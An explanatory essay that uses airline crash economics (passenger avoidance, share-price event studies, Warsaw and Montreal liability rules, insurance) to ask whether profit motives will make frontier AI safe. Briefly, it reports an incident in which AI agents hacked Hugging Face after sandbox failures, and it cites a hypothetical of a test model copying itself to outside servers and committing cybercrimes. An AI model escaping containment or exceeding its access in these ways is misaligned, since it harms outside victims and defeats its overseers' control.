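# Why market incentives favored safety in airlines but may not in frontier AI

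## Why would profit make a technology safe?

Airlines compete hard for customers, and flying is the safest way to travel. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to develop similarly. They reason that a company loses customers and money if it sells a dangerous product, so a company that wants to stay in business will make its product safe even if no one orders it to. The argument matters most for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments are still deciding how closely to supervise these companies, and could regulate them less if the pursuit of profit led them to make AI safer.

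Yann LeCun has repeatedly compared AI with aircraft since 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding his own company, AMI Labs. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had yet invented the turbojet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. He added that people could always shut down the data center running such an AI, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

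In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He expects their design to keep them safe. In a July 2025 session with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next jetliner is to blow up. He was referring to future systems that pursue a set objective within guardrails they cannot override. He conceded that writing those guardrails was "not a solved problem" but said engineers would refine them as they had refined jet engines over decades.

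Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has minimal regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and government approval, and that chatbots aren't subject to such rules because the risk of major harm from them is small. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul in October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

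LeCun expects this level of safety from AI somewhat different from what is now on sale. In the talk excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasts them with large language models, which developers make safer by fine-tuning (further training after the main training). At Brown University (2026), he warned that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous. So the turbojet comparison is partly a forecast that companies will adopt a better design, and something has to make them adopt it.

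Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), answered the same argument in 2023. LeCun had written that, at worst, nobody would find a good way to make the systems safe and nobody would deploy them. Christiano thought this put the risk unreasonably low, but he distinguished the belief that there is no threat from the belief that people will see the threat and stop. Someone who holds the second belief has good reason to support measuring the risk and to want institutions that can slow down if it is large. He saw the real disagreement as being about how much warning we will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop building AI that it could not make safe.

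In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun called this and similar incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run such agents. If he is right, a leading developer did not use good engineering that was available. LeCun's explanation is that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. But the more a company expects to pay if its agents escape, the more reason it has to hire people who do.

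### How an accident reaches the accounts

Economists can explain why a company would invest in safety without assuming it is kind, because an accident can cost it money. Customers may leave, victims may sue, its insurer may raise premiums and its share price may fall.

Customers who hear of an accident may switch to a rival, put off buying or demand a lower price. Air passengers do react this way, but usually not for long.

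Courts can make companies pay for harm through liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. In theory, both rules can lead companies to take the same precautions. A strictly liable company takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because it would otherwise have to pay for that harm. Under negligence, a company takes the same precautions if courts count exactly those as reasonable care, because taking them frees it from liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the assumptions economists use to prove such results: companies are rational, have perfect information and carry no insurance, there are no market failures, and courts work as the law intends.

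Companies buy liability insurance, and by some estimates that Trout cites, insurers make 90 percent of all payments to victims who win compensation. An insurer that sees carelessness can raise the company's premium, demand better practices or refuse cover. Insurance also turns a large, uncertain future loss into a yearly bill, which a manager may find harder to ignore. But it creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care because someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to limit this by making the company bear part of each loss and by monitoring its behavior. Insurance can make an industry safer or more careless, depending on how well insurers do this.

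A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price drops when investors expect an accident to lead to lost sales, damages or higher insurance premiums. Much of the drop reflects those losses, so adding it to them would count the same money twice. But a company also has to pay more to raise capital when investors dislike its shares. The share price moves within hours, while a court may take years, and managers who own shares lose their own money when it falls.

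### How much safety a company will buy

The transport economist Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts these losses into a single figure. Let S be the chance that a flight is safe, so that 1 − S is the chance of a crash. For each flight the airline spends e(S) on prevention: better pilots, more training, rested crews, sound maintenance. A crash costs the airline D. That sum covers the wrecked aircraft and compensation to passengers and people on the ground, and also the later costs of dearer insurance, lost passengers and dearer capital. The expected safety cost of a flight is

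ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

Savage assumes that e(S) rises ever more steeply as S approaches 1, as it would if an airline took the cheap precautions first. To find the level of safety with the lowest cost, differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

e′(S) − D = 0, so e′(S) = D

Since e′(S) keeps rising, this point is a minimum. An airline below it can add a little safety for less than the crash losses it avoids, while an airline above it would spend more on the next precaution than it would save.

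Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that a crash does $400 million of damage, that prevention costs $400 per flight when the risk of a crash is one in a million, and that every halving of the risk doubles the cost of prevention. (In symbols, e(S) = 0.0004/(1 − S) dollars, so e′(S) = 0.0004/(1 − S)², which equals $400 million when 1 − S is one in a million.)

| Chance of a crash per flight | Prevention | Expected damage | Airline's cost if it bears all the damage | Airline's cost if it bears a quarter |
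|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | $800 | $200 | $1,000 | $850 |
| 1 in 1 million | $400 | $400 | **$800** | $500 |
| 1 in 500,000 | $200 | $800 | $1,000 | **$400** |
| 1 in 250,000 | $100 | $1,600 | $1,700 | $500 |

An airline that bears all $400 million of the damage from a crash has the lowest costs when the risk is one in a million per flight. If it bears only a quarter of the damage, or $100 million, its costs are lowest at one in 500,000. Crashes then double, while the airline's own costs fall from $800 to $400 per flight. The total cost of prevention and damage rises from $800 to $1,000 per flight, and other people pay $600 of it. If the airline bore only one percent of the damage, it would choose a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original.

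The exact figures depend on the invented cost curve, but for any curve where e′(S) rises with S, a company that bears a smaller part of D chooses a lower S. The company can arrive at one in 500,000 without anyone being reckless or making an accounting error, because the other $300 million does not appear in its accounts.

Savage treats the cost-minimizing level of safety as a floor. An airline below it could both save money and attract passengers by becoming safer, so no rational airline stays there. Safety above the floor is profitable only if passengers will pay higher fares for it, which requires them to know which airline is safer. They mostly don't know, because crashes are too rare for a single airline's record to reveal much, and even safety professionals struggle to estimate a carrier's risk. If passengers could not tell airlines apart at all, every airline would, in theory, drop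 to the floor. Savage finds that actual outcomes are better than this, in part because people recognize and avoid a notorious airline.

A company can also profit from carelessness because the consequences may be delayed. An airline pays for prevention now and for crashes at some unknown later date, and Savage points out that an airline that becomes very careless may show no visible rise in its crash rate for several years. Suppose the same invented airline makes 100,000 flights a year and quietly lets its crash risk per flight rise from one in a million to one in 500,000. It saves $20 million a year on prevention and still has about a 55 percent chance of going three years without a crash. Until passengers find out about the higher risk, they keep paying the fares of a safe airline.

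### Customers and bystanders

In the example, it matters who bears the $600 cost that the airline escapes. If it falls on passengers whom the law compensates too little, they can still put some pressure on the airline by refusing to fly with it or by insisting on a lower fare. A family living under the flight path can't do either, because it isn't buying a ticket. Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who are neither its buyers nor its sellers. Pollution is the standard example.

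Trout, who works for an AI insurance business called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sorts accidents by who is harmed. Product accidents harm the seller's own customers, while third-party accidents harm people who had no dealings with the company. Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from large, rare ones, with $100 million of damage as the threshold for "large". The examples below are Trout's.

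| | Product accident | Third-party accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A power tool without certain safety features injures its user. A person follows an AI model's bad advice and suffers minor harm. | A waste plant regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. An AI model reproduces someone's copyrighted work. |
| Large and rare | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. A company uses another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug that shuts down systems widely. | A nuclear reactor melts down. An AI model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. |

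A plane crash harms customers. Passengers buy tickets from the airline, and the airline buys aircraft from the manufacturer, so if passengers lose trust in an aircraft, the manufacturer can lose orders. Aviation is therefore evidence about cases where buyers can punish the seller. In Trout's last example, the AI model commits crimes before it goes on sale, so its victims have no purchases to withhold.

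For product accidents, Trout explains, market pressure reinforces the law. Customers who understand a danger will pay less for the product, so the harm lowers the seller's income even without a court case. The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that this pressure can partly or wholly replace liability. Third-party accidents don't create this pressure, so preventing them depends far more on liability.

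Customers don't always give companies enough reason to make products safe. Trout's survey of economic models finds that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further companies' care falls below the ideal level. Competition can make products more or less safe. When safety research is a large cost that companies pay before selling anything, more rivals leave each company with fewer sales to cover that cost, so each spends less on research. But when products are close substitutes, rivals may compete on safety and provide more of it than is worth the money. Studies of real industries are also mixed, and some find that heavier liability did little or nothing for product safety.

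Cigarettes are the clearest warning against relying on customers alone to make products safe. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that smoking causes cancer, then kept selling cigarettes and paid for decades of campaigns to deny it (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The victims were loyal customers, but the disease came long after the purchase, and the companies worked to hide the connection. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the same paper, also cites the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. According to the 1977 journalistic account it follows, Ford kept producing the car after calculating that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, which in Savage's formula means that D was too small to justify the repair.

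Grey and Segerie use drug makers as a contrasting case. Drug makers also race each other to market, but they rarely skimp on safety to get there. Regulators require extensive testing before a drug is sold, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Because all three encourage safety, a good safety record does not by itself show how much customers contributed to it. The same problem arises with airlines, and Thompson's objection to LeCun was a version of it.

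### When the incentive works

Profit rewards safety to the extent that the harm from an accident has the following features. If any of them is missing, the company never bears part of that harm, or bears it too late to affect what it does.

- The harm is visible. Customers, courts and insurers cannot react to an injury that nobody notices, or to a danger that only the seller knows about.
- It comes soon. A loss ten years away weighs little against a saving this quarter, and the managers who made the saving may have left by then.
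- Someone can trace it to the company. A victim who cannot show which product did the damage will usually recover nothing, and customers will not know whom to avoid.
- Customers suffer it. Otherwise sales may hold up perfectly well after an accident, and the company feels only what the law makes it pay.
- The company can pay for it. Damage beyond everything the company owns drops out of its calculation, a difficulty that lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.
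- It happens often enough to learn from. Trout argues that frequent accidents leave competing companies less room for overconfidence, and that frequent AI disasters, if engineers could not quickly prevent them, would probably make the industry shrink and investment slow. A rare disaster gives a company years of apparent proof that its precautions are sufficient. With an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, Grey and Segerie note that nobody can learn from the mistake at all.

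## Do passengers avoid an airline after a crash?

An airline's insurers can cover most of the direct costs of a crash, but *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) points out that an airline cannot insure itself against losing customers. If passengers avoid an airline after a crash, the airline has a strong reason to prevent crashes even when insurers pay most of the other costs.

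Brookings' *Airlines are safer than ever* gives two examples of market pressure hurting an airline after a crash. It put Air Florida out of business after one of its planes crashed into the Potomac River, and it forced ValuJet to reappear as AirTran after a crash in the Everglades. These cases don't show how many other airlines had a crash and stayed in business, so economists have studied ticket sales and share prices across larger sets of accidents.

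### How many passengers leave, and for how long

Borenstein and Zimmerman used a statistical model to predict an airline's normal traffic, then measured how far its traffic fell below the prediction after a fatal accident. They found almost no effect from 1960 to 1977, when a federal agency suppressed price competition between American airlines. For 13 accidents between 1978, when Congress deregulated the industry, and 1985, they estimated that the airline lost a total of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over four months, mostly in the first two. This estimate is shaky because it rests on few accidents and is barely distinguishable from chance. Nancy Rose's review of this research, *Fear of Flying?* (1991), puts the average loss of revenue at over $100 million in 1990 dollars, with an enormous margin of error.

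Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage cites a study by Wong and Yeh of crashes there between 1981 and 1999, which found that the airline involved lost about 22 percent of its monthly demand for an average of two and a half months. The total loss was about 55 percent of one month's traffic, roughly four times the American estimate, but it was still temporary.

The best-documented recent case is the Jeju Air crash at Muan airport in South Korea, which killed 179 people on December 29, 2024. By early the next afternoon, customers had canceled about 68,000 tickets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Too Scared to Fly" Mass Cancellations*. Over 26 days, Jeju Air carried 29.3 percent fewer passengers than in the previous month, as Lee (2025) reports in *Budget carriers engage in price war to boost demand amid safety concerns*. Some of that drop was due to fewer seats rather than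 passengers avoiding the airline, because Jeju Air also decided to cut 1,878 flights up to the end of March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Passengers Plunge 37% Following Muan Airport Disaster Impact*.

By February, Jeju Air was again carrying more passengers than any other Korean budget airline, but it had cut its fares. Lee found tickets between Seoul and Jeju for under 20,000 won (about $14), less than half the usual price. Savage warns that fare cuts like these are a problem for the whole literature, because they make passenger numbers understate how much demand an airline has lost after a crash.

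In the second quarter of 2025, after its crash, Jeju Air carried 10.6 percent fewer passengers than a year earlier, but its revenue was 26.3 percent lower, according to Aviation News' *Jeju Air reports a 26.3% drop in second quarter revenue*. It therefore earned about 18 percent less per passenger, and passenger numbers alone would miss more than half of the fall in revenue. The crash may not explain all of this, since other Korean budget airlines were also under pressure to cut prices.

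Passenger numbers also took longer to recover than the older studies suggest. Jeju Air's international traffic was down 16.9 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News (2025). In April 2026 it carried 1.13 million people, slightly more than its monthly average for 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Surpasses 1 Million Monthly Passengers for Four Consecutive Months* puts the airline's share of the budget market that month at 23.8 percent, while The Korea Times' *Jin Air, T'way seek aggressive expansion in overseas route for LCC leadership* (2025) puts its 2024 share at 25.2 percent.

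American Airlines seems to have lost much less, relative to its size, after one of its regional jets collided with an Army helicopter over Washington on January 29, 2025. On its April earnings call, American Airlines (2025) estimated that the accident had reduced first-quarter revenue by about $200 million, out of $12.6 billion. That is about 5 percent of one month's revenue, half or less of what the estimate for 1978–85 would predict. But the figure is the company's own, and the effect of the crash was hard to separate from that of a weakening economy. In March, American Airlines' *Form 8-K* (2025) attributed the company's lowered forecast to both the accident and soft demand for domestic leisure travel. Sanders (2025) reported a February poll that found Americans' confidence in air travel had slipped only a little.

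Early reports of passengers' reactions can be badly wrong. Air India Flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people. Eight days later, the head of a tour operators' association estimated that Air India's bookings had fallen by about 20 percent and its fares by 8 to 15 percent, according to Telangana Today's *Air India bookings down 20 per cent* (2025). In NDTV's *The Psychological Impact Of A Plane Crash*, some travel agents reported that customers had canceled over 20 percent of bookings, while the head of one travel company thought that 5 to 7 percent of passengers were moving to other airlines.

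Official figures for domestic flights showed no such collapse. Air India's market share rose from 26.5 percent in May to 27.1 percent in June, according to Sharma's *Not everything was gloomy for Indian airlines in June* (2025). The airline also sold more of its higher-priced seats on important routes between big cities. June is a poor test, since it includes 11 days before the crash and many people had already bought their tickets. July looked somewhat worse, with the Air India group filling 78.6 percent of its seats, down 2.9 percentage points from 81.5 percent. Its main rivals' figures fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points, according to Network Thoughts' *First time since January 2022 Indian domestic industry posts negative* (2025), so the crash may account for less than two points of Air India's fall. Passengers may have avoided the airline more on international routes, where the tour operators reported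 the largest declines.

Air India has since fallen further behind its rival IndiGo, which reached a record 66.3 percent of the domestic market in June 2026. But Business Today's *IndiGo soars to highest-ever market share as Air India cuts capacity* links this to Air India cutting flights while conflict in the Middle East was disrupting the industry, so the record is weak evidence that passengers were still afraid.

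### What investors expect

Ticket sales show what passengers have done so far, while share prices also reflect the losses that investors still expect. Economists estimate those losses with an event study, which isolates the unusual part of a share's movement:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the change in the airline's share price on the day, M is the change in the market, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose an airline's shares usually rise and fall one for one with the market (α = 0, β = 1). If they fall by 2.3 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, the abnormal return is −1.3 percent.

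Borenstein and Zimmerman found the same average fall on the first trading day after 62 accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. Over two days the fall was 1.5 percent, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. The fall is too consistent to be chance, but they call it quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated accidents by cause. Rose summarizes their results for 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987. After the 34 that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two. After the 22 in which the airline was not at fault, the fall was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame. If they are right, the penalty follows accidents that airlines can work to prevent, for example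 through pilot training. Rose is less sure, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Higher insurance costs explain a third to a half of the fall in the pilot-error group, so lost customers can explain at most two thirds.

The estimates of sales lost after a crash are hard to reconcile with the estimates of lost share value. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average fall in share value at $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. Rose's figures from the same research are higher, at $12 million and over $100 million, but in both versions the lost sales are more than eight times the lost share value. Lower costs would offset some of the lost revenue, but Rose doubts they can explain the difference, because an airline saves little by flying with a few more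 empty seats. The airlines that lost the most revenue also weren't the ones whose share prices fell the most. Investors may have expected sales to recover soon, or the estimate of lost sales may be too high.

A falling share price may not make managers more careful. *Market forces and airline safety*, by Scheraga and Ornstein, found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to investors using the shares as short-term investments. It concluded that these movements give airlines no direct motive to become safer.

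### Where the passengers go

The effect of a crash on airlines' incentives for safety depends on whether frightened passengers book with another airline or stay at home. Passengers who switch give rivals a reason to be known as safer. If people become afraid of flying in general, even careful rivals lose money because of a crash they could not have prevented.

In the American data, Rose finds little sign that a crash affects other airlines' traffic or profits. The eight deadliest accidents of the deregulated period, each of which killed at least 100 people, may have raised demand for other airlines by 1 percent for a month. Taken literally, this would mean that most people who avoided the crashed airline didn't fly at all, which Rose finds hard to believe. In Taiwan, other airlines temporarily lost about 5 percent of their passengers.

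The Korean figures suggest that fear spreads to airlines that resemble the one that crashed. Lee reports that Jeju Air's traffic fell by 29.3 percent from the previous month, while two other budget carriers, Jin Air and T'way Air, lost 10.4 and 5.6 percent. Korea's two full-service airlines lost about 2 percent each. Seasonal changes could account for some of these declines, but they would explain the gap between budget and full-service airlines only if they affected budget airlines far more.

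Small American airlines have had a similar problem. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety* examines fares and passenger numbers after crashes between 1984 and 1997. When a large airline had a crash, small airlines lost passengers, while other large airlines gained none and did not start price wars to exploit the crash. But when a small airline had a crash, other small airlines raised their fares, perhaps because they expected worried passengers to switch to them and pay more for an airline that seemed safer.

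Share prices suggest that after a crash, some passengers switch airlines and some fly less. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) compared the share prices of airlines that had not crashed, based on how much each competed in the same markets as the airline that crashed. If passengers switch, the closest competitors should do best, and if people fly less, every airline should suffer, including those with no routes in common. The study found both effects. Which effect is stronger may depend on the death toll. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares fall after large disasters but rise after crashes that kill few people.

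After the Washington collision, fear seems to have affected the whole American airline industry. Good Morning America's *Major US airlines warn demand slowing* reports that bookings fell, partly recovered, then fell again when a Delta regional jet overturned on landing in Toronto on February 17. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, put the quarter's shortfall at about $500 million in an interview published by the airline. He attributed it to safety worries and to caution among companies and consumers, and said the safety worries were starting to fade.

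### Avoiding a type of aircraft

Sometimes the public suspects the aircraft and not the airline. On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso compared the DC-10's share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash. Rose reports that they found no systematic avoidance of the DC-10, but they had no data on fares, so discounts could have hidden some avoidance.

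Ten years later, a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. Barnett and two other colleagues examined travel agents' bookings on 14 routes. Compared with before the crash, one in three passengers booking in the first two weeks avoided the DC-10. Within eight weeks, DC-10 bookings were within 10 percent of their earlier level. Airlines do not seem to have cut fares on DC-10 flights, so lower prices probably don't explain why passengers returned.

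Passengers kept flying on the DC-10 in 1979, but shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of their value, or $100 million, by the end of the first trading day after the crash. They lost about another 10 percent when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, grounded every DC-10 indefinitely. The economist Andrew Chalk took these losses as evidence that market forces can compel manufacturers to invest in safety. Rose's account of the share movements suggests another explanation.

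| Shares | After the crash | After the FAA grounded the DC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas | Down about 10% | Down about another 10% |
| American Airlines | Down about 2%, possibly by chance | Down 5.3% |
| Other airlines with DC-10s | Down about 2%, possibly by chance | Down 2.9% |
| Airlines without DC-10s | No effect | No effect |

The grounding kept airlines from using aircraft they had paid for, and McDonnell Douglas might have had to make extensive changes before it could sell another DC-10. Investors would have sold shares on this news even if passengers had not cared which aircraft they flew on. The shares first fell before the grounding, but investors may already have expected the FAA to act, since it can also order expensive inspections and repairs. The FAA did not ground the fleet after the Sioux City crash. McDonnell Douglas shares then fell 0.9 percent on a day when the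 market fell 0.7 percent, and rose over the following week.

Economists also disagree about how much McDonnell Douglas lost in 1979, because its shares partly recovered when poor maintenance emerged as the likely cause. Chalk estimated a net fall of 14 to 22 percent, depending on the date in July. Gordon Karels tried to reproduce this and got results ranging from a gain of 1 percent to a loss of 21 percent, none of them statistically significant. In a broader study of 19 accidents to which aircraft failures had contributed, Chalk found that the manufacturer's shares fell by about 4 percent on average over five trading days. The effect was not significant for Boeing or Lockheed, however, and the 1979 crash probably accounts for much of the average.

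*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examined eight non-fatal incidents in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Airline shares as a whole showed no significant effect, but shares in low-cost airlines, airlines with many Boeing aircraft and airlines with poor safety records fell. It is again hard to separate the effects of reputation and regulation, because the FAA had given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality control, and slower deliveries were already disrupting airlines' plans.

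Passengers can now easily avoid a particular aircraft. The travel search engine Kayak introduced an aircraft filter in 2019, after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, use of the filter rose to 15 times the previous month's level. Kayak says the increase was from a low base and that the share of users filtering out the 737 "remains small." According to PhocusWire's *Kayak sees 15X increase in aircraft filter usage following Alaska Airlines incident*, the company had also moved the filter to a more visible place on its site. That may account for part of the rise. Kayak's figures cover searches rather than purchases, and some people who try a filter still buy the cheapest ticket.

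### What a weak reaction can mean

Rose argues that a weak passenger reaction to crashes cannot show whether passengers help keep airlines safe, because we would expect a weak reaction both if reputation worked extremely well and if it didn't work at all.

Even a very careful airline will occasionally have a crash, so passengers may learn little from one accident about how careful it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful airline has a crash risk of one in a million per flight, a careless one has twice that, and passengers think there is a 5 percent chance that their airline is careless. After a crash, they should raise that estimate to about 9.5 percent. Their estimate of the risk per flight then rises from 1.05 to about 1.10 in a million, which gives them little reason to change airlines. But if a careless airline were ten times as dangerous as a careful one, the same crash should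 raise the chance that theirs is careless from 5 percent to about 34 percent. The estimated risk would nearly triple, from 1.45 to 4.1 in a million, and many more people would have reason to leave.

Passengers might barely react to a crash because fear of losing them has already made every airline careful, so crashes are mostly bad luck. They might also barely react because they don't know which aircraft they will be on, can't judge an airline's record or don't act on what they know. An airline that became careless would lose its customers once they found out if the first explanation is right, but could stay careless and keep them if the second is. Studies of ordinary crashes can't show which is right, because they don't include cases where an airline secretly lowers its standards and passengers discover it.

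The short reactions after Sioux City and in the older American data look more like temporary fear than a lasting judgment about safety. Passengers who had learned that an airline was careless would have no reason to come back two months later unless it had improved or become much cheaper. Jeju Air's slower recovery could reflect a judgment about safety, but the airline was also offering fewer flights.

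## Who pays when an airliner crashes?

An airline that has a crash owes compensation whether or not it loses customers. The bill can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and insurers pay most of it. How much this liability encourages safety depends on what the law lets victims claim and how much of the cost insurers pass back to the airline.

### The claims

The first insurance payment usually goes to the airline for its lost aircraft. Rosenkrans (2007), in *Premium Influence (Expanded Version)*, explains that the airline and its insurers agree on the aircraft's value in advance, so the insurers typically pay within weeks. That value can range from $1 million to $250 million.

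Compensation for passengers takes longer to work out, because it depends on each person's earnings and dependents and on the country where the family can sue. In 2006 Michael Mahoney, an underwriter at GE Insurance Solutions, estimated the average award per passenger at $3.9 million in the United States, $1.5 million in Europe and Canada, $500,000 in Latin America and the Middle East, and $150,000 where awards were lowest. Compensation for 150 passenger deaths would total $585 million at the U.S. average and $22.5 million at the lowest. Lower awards mean a smaller D in Savage's formula, so an airline has less financial reason to protect passengers who can claim little.

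People on the ground are not the airline's customers, but the law often protects them better than it protects passengers. Qantas said in September 2001 that most airlines, including all Australian and American ones, had strict and unlimited liability for injuries and damage on the ground (AsiaTravelTips, 2001). Airlines therefore have to pay for this externality, which is normally small. Rosenkrans describes insurers' payments for ground damage as almost negligible across airline accidents, though a few crashes could be catastrophic. The bomb that destroyed a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 killed 259 people on board and 11 in the town.

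If a faulty part or design caused the crash, the airline can compensate the families and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Aviation insurers also cover manufacturers (Congressional Research Service, *Aviation War Risk Insurance*, 2014), so a successful claim may just move the loss from one group of insurers to another. The claim still matters for safety because it may raise the manufacturer's premiums, and only the manufacturer can fix the design.

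### From a cap to unlimited liability

For most of aviation's history, international law protected airlines from paying the full cost of a crash. Governments agreed to the Warsaw Convention in 1929, partly to help a new industry grow. The convention limited an airline's liability for a passenger's death to 125,000 francs, or about $4,900, which was low even then, according to the US Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *El Al v. Tsui Yuan Tseng*.

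Airlines had commonly made passengers sign away the right to sue, and courts often enforced those waivers. In return for the cap, the convention banned them. It also made the airline liable unless it could prove that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage, so families no longer had to prove carelessness. The cap did not apply if they could prove willful misconduct.

The United States came to see the cap as far too low. The US Department of Justice's *Elisa Chan, et al., Petitioners v. Korean Air Lines, Ltd* (1987), another Supreme Court brief, describes how the government refused to ratify a 1955 protocol that doubled the cap, then announced in 1965 that it would leave the convention. Just before the withdrawal took effect, airlines flying to and from the United States agreed to a limit of $75,000. They also gave up the defense that they had taken due care, which made them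 strictly liable up to that amount.

| Year | Rule | Limit per passenger death | Could the airline escape by proving it took care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Warsaw Convention | 125,000 francs (about $4,900) | Yes |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | 250,000 francs (about $16,600) | Yes |
| 1966 | Montreal Agreement, for flights to and from the US | $75,000 | No |
| 1997 | Agreements between airlines | None | Only for the part of a claim above a threshold |
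| 1999 | Montreal Convention, in force since 2003 | None | Only for the part of a claim above a threshold |

The $75,000 limit lasted about three decades, while inflation removed around four fifths of its value. If 100 families had each proved a loss of $2 million after a flight to New York crashed in 1995, the airline would normally have owed them $7.5 million of their $200 million in losses. After a Soviet aircraft shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, relatives argued that the limit did not apply because the airline had printed the warning about it in eight-point type instead of the required ten-point. A district court and an appeals court ruled against them.

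Airlines finally gave up the cap themselves, in agreements that the American Society of International Law's *International Air Transportation* (2014) dates to 1997. The Montreal Convention then wrote a similar system into a treaty. The text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004), divides each claim into two parts:

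- Up to a threshold, the airline is strictly liable for a death or injury caused by an accident on board or during boarding or leaving. It can reduce this only if the passenger's own carelessness contributed.
- Above the threshold, its liability has no upper limit. It avoids paying this part only if it proves that it was not negligent, or that someone else's negligence was the sole cause.

The threshold has been 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger since December 28, 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Special drawing rights are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. ICAO put the sum at about $202,500 when it announced the increase.

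This figure isn't a cap, although ICAO calls it a limit. In its standard ticket notice, IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, tells passengers that there are no financial limits for death or bodily injury.

If the 100 families made the same claims today, the airline would owe about $20 million regardless of fault. It would also owe the other $180 million unless it could prove that it wasn't negligent, so an airline that can show it was careful can still save a great deal. The treaty rules out punitive damages, however, so the airline never pays more than the harm that families can prove.

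Flying became much safer while the cap was in force. British aircraft had one fatal accident in about 8,800 flights (four in 35,330) in the last eight months of 1919, according to figures that Rosenkrans quotes. Established American airlines had one in about 4.5 million flights from 1979 to 1985, based on a rate that Rose reports. But the cap covered only international travel. Kennelly (1975), in *Aviation Law*, complained that a negligent airline might owe just $75,000 for the death of a passenger with a ticket to London, while damages for a death on a domestic flight had no such limit. Airlines that flew both kinds of route could hardly train their pilots to a lower standard for one of them, so domestic claims may have protected international passengers too. Aviation became safer without full liability on every route, but this doesn't show how safe it would have become without any liability.

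### What insurance does to the incentive

The Montreal Convention requires member countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. Lenders and leasing companies usually insist on it too. Rosenkrans reports that policies cover between $250 million and $2 billion of liability per accident, with no limit on the number of accidents in a year.

This creates moral hazard, and a discount for safety would save an airline little per flight. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that basic insurance cost the world's airlines about $2.3 billion in 2011, or $60 per flight. An average airline that halved its risk would save about $30 per flight if its insurers noticed at once and passed on all the savings.

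In practice insurers respond slowly. Nick Brown, the chief underwriting officer for airlines at the insurer Global Aerospace, told Rosenkrans that it was difficult or impossible to predict how much a safety investment would reduce a premium. Several insurers share each airline's risk and price it separately, and competition between them also affects the premium. Some insurers give discounts for collision-avoidance equipment or a good safety culture. The clearest effect appears over time, as airlines with poor safety management make more claims and pay much higher premiums.

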